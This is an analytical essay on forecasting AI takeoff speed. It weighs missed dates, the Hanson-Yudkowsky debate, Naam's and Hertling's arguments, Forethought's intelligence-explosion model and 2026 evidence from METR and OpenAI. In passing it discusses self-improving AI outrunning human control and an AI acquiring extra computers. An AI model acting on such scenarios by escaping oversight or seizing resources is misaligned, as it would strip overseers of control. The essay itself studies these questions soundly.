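The absence of superintelligence is good evidence for a gradual takeoff only if human-level AI has existed for a while. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to appear in any year from 2001 to 2020, and the takeoff after it is equally likely to last a week or ten years. By the end of 2010, superintelligence would have arrived in half of the sudden cases and none of the gradual ones, so its absence alone would lower the chance of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 33%. But anyone in 2010 could also see that human-level AI had not appeared. That rules out the half of the gradual cases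 in which takeoff had already begun, which brings the chance back to 50%.

### What the critics get right

Some early forecasts resemble the case where the probability of a sudden takeoff falls to 20%. Clemmensen derived both his date and his speed from the premise that the world already had enough computers. Yudkowsky's belief that a small team could build a seed AI likewise supported both his date and his speed.

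Suppose this belief about small teams starts at 50%. If it is true, there is a 60% chance of AI by 2010 and an 80% chance that the takeoff is sudden. If it is false, the chances are 5% and 20%. For simplicity, the date and the speed have no other connection. The chance of a sudden takeoff therefore starts at 50%. When 2010 passes with no AI, the belief about small teams falls to 30%, which lowers the chance of a sudden takeoff to 38%.

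How far the missed dates should lower the probability of a sudden takeoff depends on how hard anyone had tried to build AI. In 2005 Yudkowsky still wrote that a very small team might build it if the members were brilliant, but the Singularity Institute eventually turned from building AI to warning about it. If, given that change, even someone who believed in small teams would have put the chance of AI by 2010 at only 10%, the same calculation leaves the probability of a sudden takeoff at 49%. Garfinkel's observation about computing power and data is better evidence against the small team than the missed dates are, because it comes from what worked when people did try.

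A missed date also counts against the forecaster's judgement. Anyone who believed in a sudden takeoff mainly because Yudkowsky did should believe in it less after finding him so wrong about the date. Someone who had checked each step of the argument has much less reason to change their mind, because an author's carelessness doesn't make the argument itself any worse.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought even the first group should be careful. Replying to Garfinkel, he wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone with new ideas in a new field, and that people with clean records have often just made no big claims. He proposed correcting for overconfidence instead of ignoring the forecaster. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of his central claims and other researchers put them at 10%. Ngo's method might halve the 90% and then give it 30% of the weight:

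0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and assigning good probabilities are different skills, and that his post was about the probabilities. He is right, and the difference between 10% and 20% can matter a great deal to a decision. He was less sure of his broader claim about deferring to Yudkowsky, and later wrote that he should have either dropped it or defended it more explicitly.

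Armstrong and colleagues also found that predictions of when AI would arrive varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. If nearly everyone is bad at predicting the date, one person's missed date is weak evidence that they reason badly about AI, though it is still a good reason to distrust the next confident date.

### Arguing about speed without a date

The speed claim was never tied to the dates in the way the LessWrong critic supposed. Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow the first ultraintelligent machine, whenever it came, and the four years in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay began when AI reached human level. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed claim for weeks on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and its foreword describes the question, without giving a year, as whether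 generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities "very quickly".

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the best versions for itself, improves them in private, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work, then described the closest real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that a few brilliant ones would not have been enough even if Engelbart had seen the future.

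Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, mostly because competitors differ in how quickly their output feeds back into their own abilities. Engelbart's tools improved, but the people using them still had the same brains. So his failure is evidence about self-improving teams, but weaker evidence about a program that can edit the part of itself that does the thinking. This argument doesn't depend on when such a program arrives.

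When Hanson and Yudkowsky did discuss time, they discussed durations. Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky thought that didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He suggested that it would take "some number of years" to bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. This sequence does not depend on when it starts.

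Leaving out the date did not remove the small team from the scenario, however. In the two men's 2011 in-person debate, transcribed in the same book, Yudkowsky described the scenario he tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers find some deep insights and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The critics' evidence can count against that part of the scenario whether or not it has a date.

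Dropping dates also has a drawback, as the LessWrong critic saw. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later question on the forum, quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 statement of the intelligence explosion and asks readers to judge it against its rivals. The statement gives no date, so a missed date can't refute it. Until somebody builds a suitable machine, people have to judge it from partial evidence such as Engelbart's tools, chess ratings or the growth of research teams.

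Yudkowsky eventually rejected the method behind his own early dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called dating AI from the brain's computing power "the trick that never works". The essay came out in December 2021, and a later version of "Staring into the Singularity" had given 2021 as the year computers would match the brain. He criticized Moravec and a newer report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated the computing power needed to train a human-level AI from several biological quantities, including the computation in one human lifetime and in the whole of evolution, which gave very different dates. Yudkowsky objected that an AI would use computing power so differently from a brain that the brain's figure is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody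 could have predicted the arrival of AI by asking when engineers would manage to supply a computer with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky's critics defended the method as a way to estimate dates. Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so it made sense to give hardware "pride of place" in a forecast. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who had expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach that power by 2030. Even if both are right, their arguments don't bear on how fast a takeoff would be.

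Yudkowsky's change of mind explains why the old dates failed and leaves the argument for a self-improvement loop intact. But rejecting his low estimate of the brain's computing power also slightly weakens the case for a sudden takeoff, because the estimate had implied that an early AI would have spare computers to spread to.

### The revised dates of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, explained in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had seen no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. *AI 2027* is a scenario in the everyday sense, but it contains both a timeline and a hard takeoff, and most readers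 encountered the two together.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of the year, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. In January, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the forecasters as "backpedaling". No date had been missed, since 2027 was still a year away.

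Neither outlet used the delay as an argument against a sudden takeoff. eWeek reported that the worst risks had not vanished and might come later, and the Irish Examiner still said that AI that writes its own code would speed up progress towards superintelligence. If anything, they missed a change in speed. The headline was about the delay, but the Irish Examiner also gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, which could put several years between two events that the 2025 story had placed months apart.

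AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the comparison between the old and new dates was itself faulty. Reporters compared 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year, with something closer to a median, the date by which an event has an even chance of having happened. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030. A reporter who compared the two would announce a three-year delay although the forecaster had not changed any of the probabilities.

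The authors had moved their dates, though Kokotajlo had moved his by less than the headlines suggested. His median forecast for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. In the same post they wrote that the takeoff was at least as important to forecast as the date, "despite getting far less attention".

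Lifland's own adjustments show that arrival dates and takeoff speed can move separately. He thought the new model placed coding automation about a year and a half too early. He also thought it placed top-expert AI about a year and a half too late, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His forecast therefore started later than the model's, with roughly three years less between the two milestones.

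The reason for a delay can matter more than its length. The AI Futures Project said the later date came in large part from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Someone who accepts that estimate might also expect a weaker feedback loop afterwards, and therefore a slower takeoff. A delay caused by a shortage of electricity would not be a reason to expect this.

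The dates soon moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the two had expected. Kokotajlo's takeoff also became slightly faster. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought the dates slightly closer again, but the modelled takeoff became slower because the group had started to assume that a company benefits from a better algorithm only after training a new model with it. One of its forecasters also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would stretch even the fastest takeoff to at least six months.

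## When doubts about a sudden takeoff are taken to mean a distant arrival

Some critics took the missed dates as evidence against a sudden takeoff. Other people do the reverse and conclude that superintelligence must be far off because progress in AI looks gradual or self-improvement looks very hard.

They are partly right. Superintelligence arrives in year H + D, so a longer takeoff delays it, but only by the extra length. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the takeoff would have to last seventy years for superintelligence to arrive in 2100. With a much shorter takeoff, human-level AI itself would have to arrive much later than 2030, for some reason other than takeoff speed.

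Whatever makes minds hard for an AI to improve probably also makes them hard for people to build. But human researchers have been working against that difficulty for decades, so their pace already reflects it. A forecaster who extrapolates that pace and then adds a delay because minds are hard to design counts the difficulty twice, unless there is reason to think it is about to get worse. Max More avoided this mistake in 1998, when he accepted that human-level AI would come and doubted only the quick jump beyond it.

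### Naam's argument from difficulty

By early 2014 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam had published two posts about the Singularity on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam began by claiming that very little work on "strong" AI was under way, because few people had an incentive to do it, and that if somebody did build a strong AI, it was unlikely to have a hard takeoff.

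Naam argues against a hard takeoff by analogy with chemistry. The computing power a dollar buys has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. The exact equations become unmanageable beyond a few electrons, and even with the fastest approximate methods, the computation required grows as the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence is like this, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19% improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking, with the total approaching a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

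These figures follow from a simple rule. Give the team an intelligence of 1 and its AI an intelligence of 2. If the work grows as the square of the intelligence of the result, and every designer gets the same amount of time, then:

Intelligence of the next AI = 2 × √(intelligence of its designer)

The AI with an intelligence of 2 builds one with an intelligence of 2.83, which builds one at 3.36, and the series approaches 4 without reaching it. The original post was more pessimistic. In the version Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the AI's successor is only 70% as intelligent as the AI. That figure depends on the assumption that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build only a mind with an intelligence of 1, but the example begins with the team having built something twice as intelligent as itself.

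Even the corrected rule applies only after somebody has built an AI more intelligent than its whole design team. Such an AI would probably already count as superintelligence, so the rule can't help predict when the first superintelligence will arrive.

Naam's second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", presented a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, who had tried several assumptions about difficulty. Whenever difficulty rose faster than in proportion to intelligence, the growth levelled off. Naam concluded that almost any such difficulty rules out a runaway. But where the growth stops depends heavily on how steeply difficulty rises. If the work grows as intelligence to the power a, the same rule gives:

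Total improvement on the first AI = 2^(1/(a − 1))

| Power a | First redesign | Limit, compared with the first AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% better | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 41% better | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 59% better | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 78% better | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 88% better | 1,024 times |

At a power of 1.1, growth still levels off, but after eight redesigns the AI is about 40 times as intelligent as the first one. Naam allowed for a takeoff if difficulty was "very close" to linear, and he might have counted 1.1 as close enough. As with Yudkowsky's chain reaction, we can't calculate the speed without knowing how long each redesign takes.

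Naam's limit also depends on each AI starting its design from scratch. If each AI can build on its predecessor's work, and design difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, then intelligence grows by the same amount in every period, without limit. This corresponds to the case in Bostrom's equation where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth is steady rather than runaway, so Naam's conclusion about speed still holds.

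Gwern objects that Naam holds the AI's resources fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more computers. Gwern also points out that an agent rarely needs an exact solution. For example, route-planning programs found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, though finding the shortest tour is notoriously hard. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a hard problem, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods.

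Naam's best evidence came from Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors. The loop had helped drive Moore's Law, but the doubling time had stayed roughly constant. Hanson and Sullivan had used the same evidence in 1998, and it has the same limitation, because people still did part of the work.

### Does one argument serve both conclusions?

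Naam's reasons for expecting a distant arrival were mostly separate from his doubts about a sudden takeoff. He argued that nobody knew how to build a sentient AI, and that companies had no reason to pay for one, since nobody wants a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. He also argued that a sentient AI would raise ethical questions, such as whether switching it off was murder, that would slow research.

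He also considered uploading, and estimated that a supercomputer able to simulate a human brain at full speed would be on the market by about 2035 to 2040. But the only scanners with enough resolution destroyed the brain, and the simulations of the time left out glial cells, which he said outnumber neurons and contribute to thought. None of these points depends on how hard it is for an AI to improve itself.

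The two conclusions are easy to confuse because "Singularity" has more than one meaning. Naam wrote that the Singularity was not on the immediate horizon under any definition, and then considered the definitions in turn. He took Vinge's to mean the runaway itself. An argument that the runaway will never happen shows that it won't happen soon, but a reader who uses "Singularity" to mean superintelligence will take the same argument as a reason to expect superintelligence late. The second post makes this misreading easier, because Naam described his difficulty argument there as the one he had made in the post on why the Singularity is "Further Than it Appears".

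He linked the two ideas again in the Gizmodo interview *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, where he called smarter-than-human AI possible in principle but "tremendously harder and further away" than its keenest proponents believed. This is reasonable if "harder" refers to building the first such mind, but the N² argument is about the difficulty of each later improvement.

Another weakness in Naam's reasons for expecting a distant arrival is that they concern sentience. He could be right that sentient machines are distant and still be wrong about superintelligence, which requires ability but not sentience. He expected strong demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions, and thought it could be "all artifice", with no inner life. Demand for better secretaries of this kind is also an incentive to build superintelligence. Companies have since built far more capable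 assistants without first having to settle whether these were sentient.

### Hertling's reply

In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, William Hertling (2014), another science-fiction writer, agreed with Naam about takeoff speed but disagreed about the date. He added his own reason to doubt a hard takeoff. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself, each requiring ten hours of training and two of testing. If the AI has no spare computers and must test the ideas one at a time, a single round of improvements takes 1.4 years.

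But computing power was doubling every 18 months. After ten years the same AI would need 100 computers, and after twenty it would need one. The number of computers that ran the original AI could then run a whole civilisation of AIs, or a single mind up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling called this a soft takeoff and thought it would still produce an unknowable future, probably out of human control.

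The falling cost also weakens his objection to a hard takeoff. After ten years, 10,000 new computers could test a hundred ideas at once, which would cut the 1.4-year round to five days. So his objection is strongest for an AI that arrives as soon as the hardware allows. Shulman and Sandberg had argued the same about early arrivals in general.

Hertling responded separately to the reasons for expecting a distant Singularity. Inventors had studied gliders for nearly a century before powered engines made aeroplanes practical, and he suggested that AI might be missing a similar invention. The comparison shows how a long wait can end, but it doesn't help predict the date. He added that billions of dollars were already going into research, and that ethical problems hadn't stopped people from building nuclear bombs. Hertling accepted that Naam might be right and that the Singularity might be a hundred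 years away instead of twenty or thirty, but he worried that people who expected it to be distant would do less to prepare.

### Kurzweil's early dates without a jump

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did more than anyone else to publicise the Singularity, forecasts an early arrival and a gradual takeoff. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, and he calls this the Singularity.

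The two dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, which is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If they all come after 2029, each takes about six and a half months, which is fast but doesn't put a sudden jump in any single year.

*Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book derives formulas in which growth could become infinite in finite time. Kurzweil dismissed this result because matter and energy seem finite. He could consistently reject such runaway growth and still keep his early dates, because he had reached those dates by extrapolating exponential trends.

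*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) relays a better objection to the trends from the physicist Theodore Modis, who pointed out that growth which looks exponential at first often follows an S-curve and levels off. If growth levels off before machines reach human level, the 2029 date will be wrong. If it levels off afterwards, human-level AI may still arrive on time, but the billionfold increase may not.

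Yudkowsky, by contrast, objected that Kurzweil's takeoff was too slow. In what Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as a partly hypothetical argument, he asked Kurzweil to imagine minds running a million times as fast as ours. He doubted that such minds would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. He had made the same objection in 2007 to extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Kurzweil could accept all of this objection to his sixteen-year takeoff without changing his 2029 arrival date.

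### "Sooner" and "later" with two curves

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano reversed the usual association between a slow takeoff and a distant arrival. He wrote that people mainly disagree about what happens before superintelligence exists, so a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an online exchange between the two, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from the present.

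The table uses invented figures, where 100 is the effect that superintelligence will eventually have on the world.

| Year | Sudden | Gradual, same finish | Gradual, later finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2035 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| 2039 | 2 | 85 | 5 |
| 2040 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| 2050 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2060 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Christiano compared the sudden curve with a gradual one that reaches 100 in the same year. By 2035 the gradual curve has reached 35 and the sudden one is still at 1, so the slow takeoff brings larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky compared the sudden curve with a gradual one that starts to rise a little before the sudden one peaks, and that peaks much later. In 2040 this gradual curve is at 8 and the sudden one is at 100, so the slow takeoff brings large effects later.

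Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about the pair of curves they compare. Christiano holds the end date, H + D, fixed, so a longer takeoff has to start earlier, while Yudkowsky keeps the start date roughly fixed, so a longer takeoff finishes later. Yudkowsky objected that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable "is not a fixed point in time", because it depends on how capability grows, which is what the two sides disagree about.

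The better comparison depends on the forecaster's evidence. Someone who has a date for superintelligence but no firm view about the years before it should use Christiano's comparison. A forecaster who starts from what AI can do today should use Yudkowsky's, which implies that a slow takeoff finishes later than a fast one. How much later depends on how slow the takeoff is, so even this comparison doesn't imply that superintelligence is distant.

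The exchange is also relevant to whether gradual progress means there is plenty of time. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that such precursors might not last long or do much. He said that an hour before physicists in Chicago had the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had a pile of uranium that was almost self-sustaining.

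In another example, from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ triples every year and nobody can measure it well. Researchers publish a minor paper the year it rises from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society the year it rises from 66 to 200. The growth is smooth, but someone watching only the effects would see almost nothing until the last year, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the transformation was decades away. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he was less committed to gradual progress than this debate suggests.

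### Three years of progress in one

By 2025 forecasters could put numbers from AI research into models of the feedback loop. In August of that year, Forethought modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software while computing power stays fixed. The model gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

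The clock starts when AI can fully automate AI research. Forethought defines this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. The model then needs three main estimates:

- Automation at first makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.
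- Software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

The 60% figure assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. Matching three years of overall progress with software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. At the median, software progress starts at eight times its old pace, and holding that pace for a year would give eight years' worth of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The 60% figure therefore depends a good deal on the initial burst of labour, and the loop could be enough even if it only kept progress from slowing much.

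The model assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or understand the new systems, though such pauses would lengthen the takeoff. It also assumes that no new computers are added, which makes its estimate too slow. Forethought says that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", especially the one for how far software is from its limits.

The result falls between the positions most people took in the older arguments. An AI that starts level with the best human researchers and makes three years of progress in one year would end up well beyond them in many fields, but Forethought thinks thirty years of progress in one is very unlikely without a radically new approach. The model doesn't predict when full automation will come, and given the same inputs, it would produce the same 60% for 2027 as for 2060.

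### The evidence from 2026

AI was already doing part of AI research by 2026, but its contribution was hard to measure. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), a July report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected the available estimates. One staff survey suggested a productivity gain of about four times, and another suggested about two. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. But if writing code had taken a fifth of researchers' time, doing it eight times faster would speed up their work as a whole by only 21%.

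METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to 1.8.

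The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

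Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that many people had shortened their timelines and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treated the METR report as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

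He reached the second judgement by dividing the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The first stage looked much stronger than he had thought, because a modest rise in capability had apparently supplied a great deal of labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. A doubled pace without faster growth in computing power counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but a shortage of computing power could still cap the speedup at several times the present pace. The third stage looked a bit stronger, since some of the recent progress seemed to come from research becoming easier.

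The critic nostalgebraist doubted the first stage in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress, the critic pointed out, had roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. These learn to work through problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic might have received the same one-time gain later.

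Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this reading some support. Three of its four measures sped up around when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, did not. METR had seen internal evidence that its critics had not, but outsiders can't check how much weight that evidence deserves because of the redactions.

### OpenAI's steeper curve

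On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published another kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped that developers would use it to set shared safety limits. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own code.

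*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With the loss in natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, fell by 2% a year and then by 14% a year.

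Sevenfold faster improvement in the loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, also stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure excludes reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved a great deal.

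The reverse also seems to be true. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The cause of the faster fall matters more for takeoff speed than its size does. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered an explanation that doesn't require self-improvement. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power for larger models. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it will flatten when the backlog is gone. If AI systems doing research caused the steep section instead, better models could make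 it steeper still.

Under both explanations, OpenAI has much better base models than it had at the start of the year, so the data are some evidence that human-level AI is nearer. They are evidence of a feedback loop only if AI did much of the work. Similarly, Anthropic's doubled pace brings automation closer whether it came from AI assistance or a late gain from reinforcement learning.

### A takeoff that has not finished

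The 2026 evidence counts against the old view that AI will have almost no effect on research until a small team finds the key insight. If METR's attribution is even roughly right, AI that can't yet do all of AI research is already speeding up the people who build it, as Christiano expected. However, his formal test was about the growth of the world economy, and faster research at one company doesn't settle that.

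A gradual approach to full automation also doesn't determine what happens afterwards. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p accounts for the difficulty of dividing work among many researchers. Forethought assumes that software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months, so with the median initial speedup of eight, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. Three years of ordinary progress takes 24 doublings. The table shows how long these doublings last if p is 0.5 and the limits on software are ignored.

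| Returns to research, r | Second doubling | All 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.8 days | 5 months |
| 1 | 11.4 days | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 12.4 days | 2.4 years |

The three cases are identical until full automation and differ by less than two days in the second doubling. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, is far too imprecise to tell them apart, and it covers a period when people still did some of the research. Someone could know exactly when full automation would arrive and still not know whether the next three years' worth of progress would take five months or more than two years.

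It is also unclear whether the takeoff has begun. Until human-level AI exists, the absence of superintelligence is not evidence against a sudden takeoff.

Better data could narrow the range of r before full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examined one reason current estimates may be too high. Some new algorithms help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, the same method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and 4 times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Researchers with fixed computing power would miss most of that gain. Past progress came while computing power was growing, so it could make the loop look stronger than it is. Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months,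 and scale changes little in that time. He asked them to publish the measurements so that others could check.
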